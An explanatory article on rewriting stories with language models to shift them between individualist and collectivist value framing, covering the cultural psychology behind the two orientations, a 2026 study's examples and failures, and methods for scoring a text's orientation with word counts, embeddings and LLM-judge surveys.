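# Steering the Value Framing of Language Model Text: Rewriting Between Individualism and Collectivism, and Measuring the Change

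## Individualism and collectivism in people and in stories

Value framing is the set of values that a text presents as normal or admirable through whom it credits, what it rewards and how it resolves conflict. For example, one account of a flood rescue may lead readers to admire a brave boatman, while another account of the same rescue leads them to admire a village that worked together. A user can ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to turn one version into the other. A rewrite that changes a story's value framing but keeps its core message and events is called a narrative shift. Patil, Bavikadi and colleagues (2026) defined the term in *From We to Me*, a study of stories shifted between individualism and collectivism, two orientations that psychologists have compared across countries for more than forty years. Their study supplies most of the direct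 evidence on how well models make such shifts.

### The two orientations

Individualism means putting personal goals, autonomy and individual achievement first, while collectivism means putting group goals, duty, relationships and shared achievement first. A school-leaver who chooses a university course because it interests her, whatever her parents had hoped, is making an individualist choice. Choosing a course so that she can support her parents and younger brothers would be collectivist. Most people make both kinds of choice during their lives.

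Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared work-related values across countries, did much to establish the contrast. *Author stance and engagement in research articles on educational equity*, a 2026 comparison of Chinese and Australian scholars, summarises his account. In this account, collectivist cultures have a "we" consciousness, in which people take their identity from their groups, look to organisations for benefits and duties, and trust groups to make decisions. Individualist cultures have an "I" consciousness, in which people prize initiative, achievement and a private life, and believe individuals should decide for themselves.

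According to Noba's *Culture*, an introductory text for psychology students, the psychologist Harry Triandis held that collectivists are more likely to give up a personal preference when it conflicts with what the larger group prefers, while individualists seek personal freedom and like to voice their own opinions. Triandis also divided each orientation by its attitude to rank. In "vertical" societies some people have higher status than others, and in "horizontal" ones most people have about the same status. The text's examples are the United States for vertical individualism, Denmark for horizontal individualism, Japan for vertical collectivism and the Israeli kibbutz for horizontal collectivism. Stories can differ in the same way. A tale about a self-made millionaire and a tale about eccentric neighbours who live as equals are both individualist, but only the first celebrates rising above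 other people.

In 1991, Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama made "self-construal" the standard term for how people define themselves, either as separate persons (independent) or through relationships and roles (interdependent). Noba suggests completing the sentence "I am..." ten times as an exercise. People with an independent self-construal tend to write traits, such as "I am honest", while people with an interdependent one are more likely to write "I am a sister" or "I am a good friend". In *Culture and the Mind*, a review of cultural psychology for readers in design and advertising, Masuda, Wang and colleagues (2012) illustrate the same difference with two sayings. North Americans say that the squeaky wheel gets the oil, while East Asians say that the nail that sticks out gets a pounding.

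These descriptions are simplified, since people within a country vary a great deal. According to Noba, neither pattern is the correct way to live, as individualist societies often allow more social freedom and collectivist ones often have better safety nets. *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, 2002) pooled the results of many earlier studies and found that European Americans, on average, valued personal independence more and felt less duty to their in-groups than other people did, but were not more individualistic than African Americans. Psychologists also disagree about whether the two orientations are opposites or separate traits, each of which a person can have a lot or a little of.

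Oyserman, Sorensen and colleagues (2009), in *Connecting and Separating Mind-Sets*, argued that people everywhere can think in both individualist and collectivist ways, and that societies differ in how often everyday situations prompt each one. To test this, they asked participants to circle the pronouns in a short paragraph, which were singular in one version ("I") and plural in the other ("we", "our", "us"). The participants then did an unrelated task. In the last of the eight experiments, students at the University of Michigan answered verbal questions from practice papers for the GRE, an American admissions test. Those who had circled plural pronouns got 51 per cent right, against 61 per cent for the singular group and 57 per cent for students who had circled nothing. The researchers had predicted this gap, because the test rewards distinguishing one answer from the others. Across all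 eight experiments, with participants in Korea, Hong Kong, Norway and the United States, the average effect was about a third of a standard deviation. This effect is modest, and many findings of this type in social psychology have since failed to replicate, but if it is real, a few words can prompt a reader to think in a more individualist or collectivist way.

### How a story carries values

At the opening ceremony of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, a nine-year-old girl named Lin Miaoke stood alone on stage while the audience heard a patriotic song sung by another girl, Yang Peiyi, who was out of sight. Oyserman, Sorensen and colleagues begin their article with two interpretations of this event. The American press wrote about two separate children, each of whom might be harmed by learning that she was not pretty enough, or did not sing well enough, to perform alone. The Chinese officials who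 had made the decision saw one joint performance in which each girl had done her part for the country. Nobody disputed the facts, but the two accounts differed in whom they treated as the main character and what they counted as success. A reader could absorb either set of values without reading a sentence about individualism or collectivism.

To frame a story as individualist or collectivist, a writer first chooses who acts. In one story that Patil and colleagues used, a spring will awaken "only when all hands dig", young and old, weak and strong. In the individualist rewrite, it awakens "only when one determined soul digs". The rewrite keeps the spring, the digging and the water but changes who does the work. The number of characters can also differ between countries. Toshie Imada compared elementary school textbooks and found fewer characters in the American books than in the Japanese ones,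 according to *Cultural Differences in Visual Contents in Picture Books*.

Markus, Kitayama and three co-authors, whose work Masuda and colleagues describe, compared how Japanese and American media explained athletes' performances at the 2000 and 2002 Olympics. American commentators mainly cited the athlete's good personal qualities and the qualities of her competitors. Japanese commentators mixed personal qualities with the athlete's background, her feelings and the people around her. The researchers then asked Japanese and American participants to choose the facts they would include in a report on a winning athlete. The Japanese participants favoured facts about her coach and team, her wish not to let the team down, and her doubts before the race. The Americans preferred facts about her dedication and how she stood out from the crowd. This second study is more relevant to rewriting because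 selecting different facts about the same kind of event was enough to change who got the credit.

A writer also has to choose how a story's conflict ends. Patil and colleagues associate individualism with endings in which someone stands up for personal rights and gets justice, and collectivism with compromise and reconciliation. Noba's account of anger might explain why this difference feels natural to readers. People with an independent sense of self tend to get angry when they can't get what they want or when something they value is attacked, and they complain of unfair treatment. In interdependent cultures such as Japan, anger is unpleasant mostly because it signals a lack of harmony between people. Getting justice resolves the first kind of anger, but resolving the second requires the people involved to reconcile.

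Evidence on whole plots is more mixed. *Contrasting the narrative structure of Japanese folktales and Grimms’ fairy tales* (2026) compares 21 popular tales by the Brothers Grimm with 19 popular Japanese ones. Both groups included tales that reward good and punish evil. Only the Grimm tales had a hero who goes on an adventurous journey to a happy ending, while only the Japanese tales had wondrous events after which life returns to where it started. A lone hero who succeeds fits the individualist pattern well enough, but a return to the starting point is less obviously collectivist. The difference may have more to do with what counts as a satisfying ending in each country than with the individual and the group.

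*I think I can*, a comparison of preschool storybooks from Indonesia, Japan and the United States, tested the more direct prediction that the countries would differ in who benefits when the characters overcome their main challenge. It found no significant difference across 20 books from each country (p = 0.199). Nearly all the stories ended in success, and the benefit usually went to the main characters or to them and others together, but never to others alone. A sample of 60 books could miss a modest difference, but the result is a reason not to guess a story's value framing from its country of origin.

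### What the comparison of cultural products found

Single comparisons like these can mislead. The broadest evidence comes from *Measuring Culture Outside the Head* (Morling and Lamoreaux, 2008), a meta-analysis that combines the numerical results of many studies of "cultural products". These are tangible, public representations of culture, such as advertisements and popular texts. Products from Western countries, mostly the United States, were more individualistic and less collectivistic than products from countries that psychologists class as collectivist, including Korea, Japan, China and Mexico.

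They also compared the gap with the one that Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier had found in questionnaires, where people describe themselves. Cultural products such as advertisements and schoolbooks differed more between the two groups of countries than people's self-descriptions did. This may be because writers and advertisers tend to present an ideal, and ideals can differ more between countries than people do.

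This result supports the idea that texts differ measurably in how individualist or collectivist they are, so rewriting a text to shift it from one towards the other is a meaningful change. It also gives a rough picture of real individualist and collectivist texts, which a reader could compare with a machine's version. But the gap is an average over many products, so it can't be used to classify a particular story. A Korean advertisement may well sell a phone by appealing to personal style. The comparison also doesn't show how the texts affect their readers.

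Golubickis, Jalalian and colleagues (2026), in *Are societies becoming more self-centric?*, studied the lyrics of each year's top ten songs over fifty years, starting in 1970, in the United States, Germany, Japan and Hong Kong. The sample contained 2,000 songs and about 391,000 words. They used a computer program to count the share of pronouns such as "I" and "me", which psychologists use as a marker of self-focus. The share rose in the United States and Germany but not in Japan or Hong Kong. Unlike an earlier study of American hits, they found no decline in "we" and "us" in the two Western countries as "I" became more common. A text can apparently gain in self-focus without losing its references to the group, so a rewrite that adds a determined hero may leave the collectivist parts of a story unchanged.

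### Language models and how people instruct them

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training makes it follow instructions. The prompt is the text a user types in, which may be a question, an instruction or a whole story to be worked on. In a zero-shot prompt, the user describes the task but gives no examples of it done well.

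In zero-shot rewriting, the model receives only an instruction to move a text toward a value. Patil and colleagues used "Make the following story more individualistic", replacing the last word with "collectivistic" for the opposite direction. The instruction did not define either word, identify the relevant sentences, or specify how much the model could change before the story became a different one. Their alternative was guided revision, in which a diagnosis of the text determines which passage the model should change next and in what respect.

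Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that rates text, to score the rewrites. Patil and colleagues had a model answer a fixed list of questions about each story on a scale from 1 to 5. An LLM judge makes it practical to score hundreds of rewrites, but until researchers check the scores against what people think, they are only one model's ratings of another model's text, or sometimes of its own.

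### Why people reframe texts

Advertisers have had reason to care about value framing for decades. *Culture and Business*, a review of cultural psychology for marketing, describes an early comparison of American and Korean advertisements. The American ones emphasized personal success and independence, while the Korean ones emphasized family, harmony and benefits to the in-group. Each audience found the kind from its own country more persuasive. According to *The effectiveness of adapting advertising appeals to cultural values* (2019), a 2009 meta-analysis by Jos Hornikx and Daniel O'Keefe found that audiences liked advertisements better, and were more persuaded by them, when the appeal matched their culture's values. The advantage was clearest for individualism and collectivism.

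These results concern advertisements, which are written to sell something. Patil and colleagues did not test with readers whether a change of framing would make a folk tale or a news report more persuasive. They start from the more general claim that communication works better when a message fits its audience's view of the world, and they name diplomacy, journalism and efforts to reduce political polarization as areas that depend on it. A public health office that wants the same advice to reach two communities, for instance, might keep the facts fixed but tell one community about a woman who protected her own health and the other about a family that looked after its grandmother.

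Patil and colleagues note that information operations, meaning organised military or intelligence efforts to influence what a population believes, also tailor messages to specific audiences, and that parties to current conflicts describe the same events differently to their own public, their allies and their adversaries. They write that their method could produce messages that fit a community's narratives or "strategically contrast" with them. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the research through its CONNECT programme, and the work is linked to a provisional US patent application of June 2026 on "reframing texts".

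## What counts as a change of value framing

Patil and colleagues define a narrative shift as a rewrite that changes a text's orientation while keeping its core message and events. A rewrite is only a paraphrase if the orientation stays the same, and it is a new story if the orientation changes but little else of the original survives.

The formal definition covers both message and events, but the abstract mentions only the "core message". This difference matters because a change to a text can alter its plot but preserve its message.

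### Related kinds of rewriting

Suppose the original text is: "Rosa's bakery burned down in March. Her neighbours lent her an oven, and by June she was selling bread again." An individualist rewrite might be: "Rosa lost her bakery to a fire in March. With a borrowed oven and her own determination, she was selling bread again by June." The fire, the loan and the return to selling bread remain, but Rosa now gets most of the credit.

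Style transfer changes the tone. "Rosa's place went up in smoke in March, but the neighbours sorted her out with an oven and she was back at it by June" is chattier than the original but still credits the neighbours. *Text Style Transfer* (2024), an introduction to the field, defines the task as controlling attributes such as politeness, formality or sentiment while preserving the content that doesn't depend on style. Some methods assume that each word carries either style or content, never both. This assumption fails for value framing because the word "neighbours" identifies who helped Rosa, which is content, and also makes the story collectivist.

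Cultural adaptation changes names, food, customs and other references to suit a new audience: "Meera's dosa stall burned down in March. Her neighbours lent her a griddle, and by June she was selling dosas again." In *Translating Across Cultures*, Singh, Patidar and Vig (2024) had language models adapt dialogue from the American sitcom *Friends* for India. The items to adapt included food, clothes, holidays, institutions, gestures, slang and jokes. The researchers note that adapters of plays and films usually keep the plot, characters and central theme.

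An adapted story can seem to express different values when only its surface details have changed. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "templated" localization, which puts local names and objects into one generic plot, from "holistic" localization, in which the plot, themes and values differ too. In the templated example, Mark, an American, buys a sandwich and Biren, an Indian, buys a samosa, and both return the extra change they were given by mistake. In the holistic example, Mark takes five dollars back to a bagel shop, while Biren, a tired driver in Mumbai at the end of his shift, turns round to return a passenger's bag.

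They then asked five models for children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. Only 9 to 17 per cent of the vocabulary, depending on the model, distinguished one nationality's stories from another's, and the stories were more alike once those words were removed. The models were small or are now old, and they were writing new stories, not revising existing ones. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a change of names and food as evidence of a change of values. A narrative shift differs from both kinds of localization because it must change the values while keeping the plot.

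A change of stance alters a text's conclusion. One letter to a newspaper might use Rosa's story to argue that the town needs no relief fund because neighbours look after each other, while another might use it to argue that the town needs one because the next shopkeeper's neighbours may be less helpful. Both letters treat mutual help as admirable. *ENTRUST* (Chakrabarty, Hidey and Muresan, 2021) did the opposite, trying to change how an argument sounds without changing what it claims. Its system rewrote arguments with more positive connotations, then automatically checked whether the literal meaning had survived. Such rewriting is closer to a narrative shift than a change of stance is, although it changed the associations of words and did not try to change whom a story presents as admirable.

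Translation is meant to change only the language. In "Los vecinos de Rosa le prestaron un horno", the neighbours still get credit for lending Rosa the oven.

### The spring, the match girl and the warrior women

The story of the spring that wakes "only when all hands dig" shows how hard it can be to meet both conditions. The direct request left that sentence unchanged, so Patil and colleagues counted it as a failure. Guided revision brought in the "one determined soul" but kept the sentence before it, in which the spring "will not rise for the feet of a few". As a result, the spring now rises for one person but not for a few. This contradiction probably comes from the instructions, which told the model to update only a selected segment of the story.

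This rewrite plainly changes the orientation, but it is doubtful that it keeps the message and events. The sentence sets a condition for the rest of the plot, so a later scene in which the whole village digs would no longer fit. The message has also changed from "everyone is needed" to "one person is enough", which is nearly the opposite.

The second example comes from Hans Christian Andersen's *The Little Matchstick Girl*, in which a poor girl tries to sell matches in the snow on New Year's Eve. Nobody buys any, and she stays outside partly because her father would beat her for coming home without money. She strikes matches for warmth and sees a stove, a roast goose, a Christmas tree and finally her dead grandmother, the only person who had ever been good to her. By morning she has frozen to death, and people remark that she wanted to warm herself.

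Patil and colleagues treat the tale as individualist and show two passages from each collectivist rewrite. In the first, the girl looks through a wall at a table laid for dinner. The direct rewrite keeps the white tablecloth and the goose, and is labeled "maintains individualism". Guided revision replaces the dinner with a community sharing stories and warmth. A lonely child might reasonably imagine company, but this version leaves out the food the hungry girl longed for.

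The passages about her death differ more. In the guided revision, the community gathers around the girl in "a circle of warmth and unity" to give her love and care, and the passage no longer mentions that she died. In the direct rewrite, the community wakes on New Year's Day, finds that she has "succumbed to the cold", and gathers round, moved by the sight. Patil and colleagues mark the direct version as a failure and the guided version as a success.

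By the paper's own definition, guided revision arguably deserves a less favourable verdict on this passage. It moves further towards collectivism, but does so by giving the girl help that nobody gives her in Andersen's story. The direct rewrite keeps her death, the most important event, and still makes a small shift, since Andersen's townspeople only comment on the body while those in the rewrite grieve together. The starting label is also open to doubt. A reader could take the original as a collectivist criticism of a town that let a child freeze. In that case, the caring community in the guided revision removes the criticism along with the death.

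A third example, a charity's account of women farmers in Nicaragua, involves real people. The women thank the charity's staff for giving them the opportunity to learn. In the guided rewrite, one of them says that she is proud of her own determination and that her "drive and ambition" allowed her to learn. This is a clear individualist shift, but the quotation is invented and changes the explanation of how she learned to farm. The direct rewrite keeps the gratitude, though it wrongly attributes the group's words to a woman called Andria. Changes like these may be harmless in a folk tale, but in an account of real people they are errors that a newspaper would have to correct.

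### Why framing and events overlap

These examples suggest a general argument:

1. A narrative shift must keep the events of the original.
2. Many of the signs that make a story individualist or collectivist are events, such as who helped and who won.
3. So a large shift will often change events, and a rewrite that does this has failed to meet the definition.

The first premise follows from the definition. The best evidence for the second is the list of questions that Patil and colleagues use to rate stories. It has twenty pairs of individualist and collectivist questions, and at least five pairs concern what happens in the story: who makes the decisions at turning points, how characters overcome obstacles, who receives awards, who faces the climax, and how the conflict ends. A model that turns a joint victory into a solo one will change the plot and raise the individualist rating on several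 of these questions.

Researchers met an earlier form of this problem when they tried to change the sentiment of a text, such as by turning a negative restaurant review into a positive one. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of the field, agrees with critics who thought the task contradictory if sentiment depends on a text's meaning. "The soup was cold" can't become praise without changing what it says about the soup. Researchers still worked on the task, partly because large datasets existed and success was easy to recognise from a few words.

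The conclusion is qualified with "often" because the overlap is only partial. Other questions on the list concern which qualities a story celebrates, what it treats as a virtue, or whether it presents people as defined by their traits or their roles. A writer can change many of these through emphasis and comment. Patil and colleagues also score a rewrite by the median, or middle value, of its twenty ratings, so in principle a story could score high while the five ratings about events stayed low. Narrative shift may therefore still be possible, but changing the plot is a shortcut to a high score, and the scoring does nothing to discourage it.

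### Is the core message looser than the plot?

The best reply is that a faithful rewrite only has to keep the core message, which doesn't depend on every detail of the plot. *Advancing an Ontology of Stories* (Stevenson, 2009) discusses a dilemma from the philosopher Aaron Smuts that helps explain the appeal of this reply. If two tellings count as the same story only when everything true in one is true in the other, almost nobody tells the same story twice. A comic-strip version of the Parable of the Sower in which the sower has brown hair would be a different story. It seems more sensible to require only a shared core, which for *Romeo and Juliet* might be two lovers from opposing groups whose plans end in tragedy.

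Language models can keep a lesson while changing the events. In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) had four models write stories from proverbs, and then from the same proverbs in another language. In one story for "more haste, less speed", someone rushes to a job interview and fails, while in its counterpart a café worker stays calm and succeeds. An Arabic proverb about a caravan that keeps moving while dogs bark led to a story about a group's journey through the desert. Its German equivalent led to a more individualist story with much the same lesson, about a romance writer who pursues his ambitions despite distractions.

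Of 500 highly similar pairs of stories, 96 per cent differed in who acted. The researchers had selected pairs partly because roles had changed, so this figure can't be taken as a rate for all the stories. The models were also writing new stories from a proverb, with no original plot to preserve. Still, the examples show that a lesson can stay the same when the hero, the setting and even the ending change.

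Human readers seem to give weight to themes as well. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) asked twelve annotators which of two plot summaries was more like a third. They kept only difficult comparisons, on which two language models disagreed. The annotators could mark three aspects as important to their choice: the abstract theme, the course of action (what happens, in order) and the outcomes. They marked the theme in 98.6 per cent of cases, the course of action in about 70 per cent and the outcomes in about 42 per cent. But their agreement on which aspects mattered in a given case was only 0.05 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So even though readers nearly always rely on a theme, they may not rely on the same one.

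The first problem with the reply is that the "core message" depends partly on the reader, even when the text doesn't change. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, give the example of Aesop's fable in which a hardworking ant refuses to share its food with a grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and a more collectivist reader that those with resources should share. Anyone who wants to defend a rewrite can therefore pick a message broad enough that the rewrite preserves it. For example, the guided version of the match girl story keeps "a freezing child needs warmth" but loses "people noticed her too late".

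A second problem is that it becomes harder to distinguish the same story from the same kind of story. Stevenson's example, again from Smuts, is the film *Maid in Manhattan*, which tells a Cinderella story without telling the story of Cinderella. Stevenson's solution is to treat a story as something with a history, like a chair that remains the same chair after someone repaints it. A retelling then needs the right causal connection to an earlier telling, and a teller who intends to tell that story. This explains how a folk tale can change over generations and remain the same story, and a version in which the match girl survives could count as a retelling. But it sets no fixed limit on the changes, so it gives little help to an editor who needs to know how much a model may alter.

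The third drawback is the most serious for this kind of rewriting, because in many stories the core message is itself a value. If the point of the spring story is that a village survives by working together, an individualist rewrite can't keep that point and also change the orientation. Someone could restate the message as "effort brings water", but only by removing the part that the user asked the model to change. So the looser standard allows some plot changes, but it creates a new conflict between the two conditions in stories with a strong moral.

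### Listing the fixed facts

In practice, the user can avoid this dispute by listing the facts that the rewrite may not change before asking for it. A user who waits until afterwards can easily decide that whatever the model dropped was unimportant. The list should also go in the prompt. In Patil and colleagues' study, neither the direct request nor the instructions for guided revision told the model to keep the events.

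A list of what a rewrite should preserve could start with the course of action, who did what, and the outcomes. Actions and outcomes need separate entries because nearly identical events can lead to opposite outcomes, as the annotation guidelines in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) point out. The guidelines exclude names, setting, style, length and level of detail from judgements of how similar two stories are. That works for comparing plots, but a news editor would also want the list to include names, places, direct quotations and any statement about what caused what. The rewritten account of the Nicaraguan farmers would fail on quotations and causal statements.

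The user also needs to decide whether the model may change characters' motives, because a writer can change a story's values through motives alone. For example, two versions of a Sumerian story differ only in the reason for choosing a warrior. Keeping the motives unchanged makes the rewrite more faithful but gives the model less room to shift the framing.

For the match girl, the list might be: she sells nothing, she is afraid to go home, she strikes the matches and has visions, nobody helps her, she freezes to death, and people find her in the morning. The user then checks whether the rewrite keeps, contradicts or omits each item. Omissions count because the guided passage leaves out the girl's death without ever stating that she lived. Numerical measures of fidelity can help find large changes, but they don't account for her death mattering more than the tablecloth.

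A collectivist version could pass this test. The people who find her might realise that they had all walked past her the evening before, and the narrator might treat her death as the whole town's failure. The spring story leaves less room for reframing. If the list includes "the spring wakes only when everyone digs", an individualist version can dwell on one digger's courage or blisters, but she can't wake the spring alone.

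## Scoring how individualist or collectivist a text is

A rewrite can keep every fact on such a list and leave the story's values exactly as they were. To find out whether the values have moved, researchers use an orientation score, a number that says how individualist or collectivist a text is by a given measure. They can count words, compare the text with questionnaire items, or have a language model answer a survey about it. They can also look at the moral that people or models draw from the story. Two invented sentences show how differently these methods work:

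- "I rebuilt the bridge with my own hands, and the town gave me a medal."
- "We rebuilt the bridge together, and the town gave us a medal."

Most readers would probably call the "I" sentence individualist and the "we" sentence collectivist, so a usable measure should at least tell them apart.

### Counting words

The simplest method is to count pronouns. Ogihara (2017) explains in *Temporal Changes in Individualism and Their Ramification in Japan* that earlier research had linked "I", "my", "me" and "mine" to individualist tendencies, and "we", "our", "us" and "ours" to collectivist ones. A program counts the words in a text that match each list and divides each count by the total number of words. The "I" sentence has three singular pronouns in 15 words, or 20 per cent, and no plural ones. The "we" sentence has two plural pronouns in 12 words, or about 17 per cent, and no singular ones.

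Researchers also count words that express values, such as "independent". Golubickis and colleagues cite earlier studies of American books published between 1960 and 2008, which found that singular pronouns became 42 per cent more common and plural ones 10 per cent less common. Words such as "unique" and phrases such as "all about me" also became more common. The only word in the two bridge sentences that might count as a value word is "together", so the result would depend on whether the list included it.

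Counting pronouns takes little effort, and anyone who repeats it gets the same number. It works best on large collections, where odd uses of a word tend to average out, though they may not in a single story. "Ana rebuilt the bridge with her own hands, and the town gave her a medal" is as individualist as the "I" sentence but scores zero because it has no first-person pronouns, and many folk tales use the third person throughout. The sentence "I did what my father and my village asked of me" is about duty, but four of its 11 words are first-person singular pronouns, so its score of 36 per cent would make it seem much more individualist than the sentence about Ana.

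The counts also mean different things in different languages. Turkish speakers often leave out the word for "I" because the verb ending already shows who is acting, as in "köprüyü onardım" ("I repaired the bridge"). *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents* (2026), a study of Turkish sentence completions, points out that a speaker who includes the pronoun may be adding emphasis or contrast. Japanese speakers drop pronouns too. In the song study by Golubickis and colleagues, the trend within each country is therefore safer evidence than the difference in level between countries.

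A rewriting model can easily change a text's pronoun count. In the account of the Nicaraguan farmers, guided revision turned "Now we feel empowered" into "Now I feel empowered". A pronoun count gives that change the same weight as a more important one, where the speaker takes credit for what the charity's staff had taught her.

### Comparing a text with questionnaire items

Psychologists usually measure individualism and collectivism in people by asking how much they agree with a set of statements. For example, a 16-item questionnaire by Triandis and Michele Gelfand includes the statement "I'd rather depend on myself than others". *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, reproduces this questionnaire. Researchers can reuse such statements to score a text by measuring how close it is to them in meaning.

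To do so they need embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Dead Minds*, applied the method to classical Chinese texts in five steps:

1. Choose a questionnaire about the orientation.
2. Put its items into the language of the texts.
3. Compute an embedding for each item.
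4. Compute an embedding for the text.
5. Calculate the cosine similarity between the text and the items.

The formula for cosine similarity is:

cos(t, q) = (t · q) / (|t| × |q|)

t is the embedding of the text and q is the embedding of an item. t · q is the sum of each number in t multiplied by the matching number in q. Dividing by the lengths |t| and |q| makes the result depend only on the directions of the two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

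Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the item about depending on oneself has the embedding (1, 0), the "I" sentence has (4, 3) and the "we" sentence has (3, 4). Both sentence embeddings have length 5, so the similarity to the item is 4/5 = 0.8 for the "I" sentence and 3/5 = 0.6 for the "we" sentence. The researcher repeats this for every individualist item and averages each sentence's similarities.

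In this example the "we" sentence still gets 0.6, which sounds fairly individualist. Part of any similarity comes from features that have nothing to do with values, such as plain wording or a speaker who talks about their own life. Mutaf, Ylandilolu and Atari (2026), in *Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers*, dealt with this by writing sentences that deny each item as well as sentences that restate it. For the item "I am unique, different from everyone else", one of the opposed sentences means roughly "I have no distinction over anyone". They then calculated a contrast score:

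contrast score = average cos(t, aligned sentences) − average cos(t, opposed sentences)

If an opposed sentence has the embedding (0, 1), the "I" sentence scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and the "we" sentence scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The subtraction removes much of what a text has in common with both sets of sentences. Individualism and collectivism each have a contrast score, so a text can score high on both, which is consistent with the view that they are separate traits.

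The method can handle Ana's sentence, since it doesn't depend on the word "I". Its main weakness is that embeddings also reflect a text's subject. The Triandis and Gelfand questionnaire includes the collectivist item "If a co-worker gets a prize, I would feel proud". Both bridge sentences mention a medal, so the embeddings of both could be close to this item's, even for the sentence about working alone. Style can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by replacing each English item with a similar quotation from a classical Chinese text instead of translating it.

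Mutaf and colleagues found signs of the subject problem when they scored more than 54,000 Istanbul court records, written between 1513 and 1911, for individualism, collectivism and honour. The ten most individualist records all concerned the freeing of enslaved people, and the ten most collectivist all concerned religious endowments. The researchers argue that both results make sense, because freeing someone creates a separate legal person and an endowment turns private wealth into a shared institution. But deeds freeing enslaved people also dominated the top of the honour ranking, which the researchers warn may be due to standard legal phrases. Since the same type of document ranked highest on two different scales, the scores probably depend partly on document type.

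This problem should be smaller for a rewrite, because both versions tell the same story and the effect of their shared subject largely cancels out when their scores are compared. A model could still move the score by adding words such as "determination" or "community" without changing who does what.

### A survey that a language model answers

In a diagnostic survey, a language model answers questions about the story directly. Patil and colleagues, whose team included social scientists, wrote 20 pairs of questions, each with an individualist and a collectivist version. Each pair covers one feature of a story, such as its main conflict or the characters' goals. For recognition, the individualist question is whether awards and status go "primarily to the single protagonist", and the collectivist question is whether they go "primarily to the group, ensemble, or community effort". The model answers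 each question on a 1-to-5 scale, where a higher number means a stronger fit with that orientation. The story's score for each orientation is the median of the 20 answers for that orientation.

On the recognition questions, a judge would presumably give the "I" sentence a 5 for individualism and the "we" sentence a 5 for collectivism. Ana's sentence should get the same rating as the "I" sentence, because the questions are about who gets the credit. The survey should also score the sentence about obeying a father and a village more accurately than a pronoun count would, since another question is whether "social norms, group expectations, or communal values" guide the characters' actions.

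The survey suits whole stories better than single sentences. The "I" sentence has no climax and no journey of self-discovery, so many of the questions don't apply to it. If a judge answered 1 to twelve such questions and 5 to the other eight, the median would be 1, the lowest possible score, even though the sentence is plainly individualist. Changing one answer can also move the median a lot. A story with ten answers of 1 and ten of 4 has a median of 2.5, and changing a single 1 to a 4 raises it to 4.

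Some of the questions rest on debatable assumptions about individualism and collectivism. One asks whether the story accepts inequality "as a natural consequence of individual achievement", while its collectivist counterpart asks whether the story emphasizes equality. A tale about eccentric neighbours who live as equals would rate as collectivist on this pair, although Triandis would have called it horizontal individualism. A tale that honours obedience to high-ranking elders would rate low on the same collectivist question, although it fits his description of vertical collectivism. Many questions also ask whether a story does one thing "rather than" another, so they have no obvious answer for a story in which a brave girl and her village both matter.

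### Stable scores and correct scores

Patil and colleagues had the model answer the survey ten times for some of the stories and found that the ratings were stable. This is evidence that the scores are repeatable, but not that they are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. A judge that rated every story with one main character as individualist would be perfectly repeatable, but it would be wrong about a story in which the main character gives up everything for her family.

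Other research shows that an LLM judge's scores can be repeatable without matching human ratings. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes a comparison in which two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each response three times and nine people rated the same responses independently. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which summarises earlier work, reports that two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's ratings. Larger judges can do much better, and the same paper cites strong models that agreed with human preferences over 80 per cent of the time on general chat tasks. It also reports that judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves, which is a concern when one model both rewrites a story and rates it.

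Ratings can vary more between judges than between repeated runs of the same judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge's verdicts matched across repeated trials 86 per cent of the time, but different judges' verdicts matched only 76 per cent of the time. Ten runs of one model can't reveal disagreement between judges. At a minimum, the same judge should rate the original and the rewrite.

Patil and colleagues don't report comparing the survey's ratings with those of human readers. Their closest check on validity is to compare the ratings with the labels they had already given their stories, 90 individualist and 28 collectivist. The individualist stories mostly follow a rags-to-riches plot and come from classic American literature and biographies of successful people. The collectivist stories come from African, Asian and Latin American traditions, along with Western stories that emphasize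 relationships or criticise individualism.

When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered the survey, nine of the 28 collectivist stories scored closer to the individualist end and six scored neutral. The scores matched the label for only 13, or 46 per cent. They matched much more often for the individualist stories, just two of which scored neutral.

Either the labels or the survey could be inaccurate. The researchers chose the collectivist stories partly by where they came from, and a story from a collectivist tradition can still have a self-reliant hero. Alternatively, the survey may be biased towards individualism, because its first question is about following one main character, and many stories of any origin do that. Rags-to-riches stories are also an easy test, since they match several individualist questions almost word for word. Ratings from human readers would help decide between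 these explanations.

The mismatch also affects how to interpret the rewriting results. Patil and colleagues report that all of these stories were successfully transformed, including the nine that were already on the individualist side before rewriting. The same survey guides the revisions and grades them, so any flaw in it affects both steps.

### A comparison with expert readers

Mutaf and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgements. Three annotators with degrees in history or Turkish philology read 440 court records and used a codebook with definitions and examples to mark whether individualism and collectivism were present in each. The majority view became the record's label. The researchers then tested embedding models and seven LLMs with freely available weights against these labels.

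| | Individualism | Collectivism |
|---|---|---|
| Records in which the majority found it | 368 of 440 | 84 of 438 |
| Agreement among annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B without examples (balanced accuracy) | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B with examples (balanced accuracy) | 0.83 | 0.63 |

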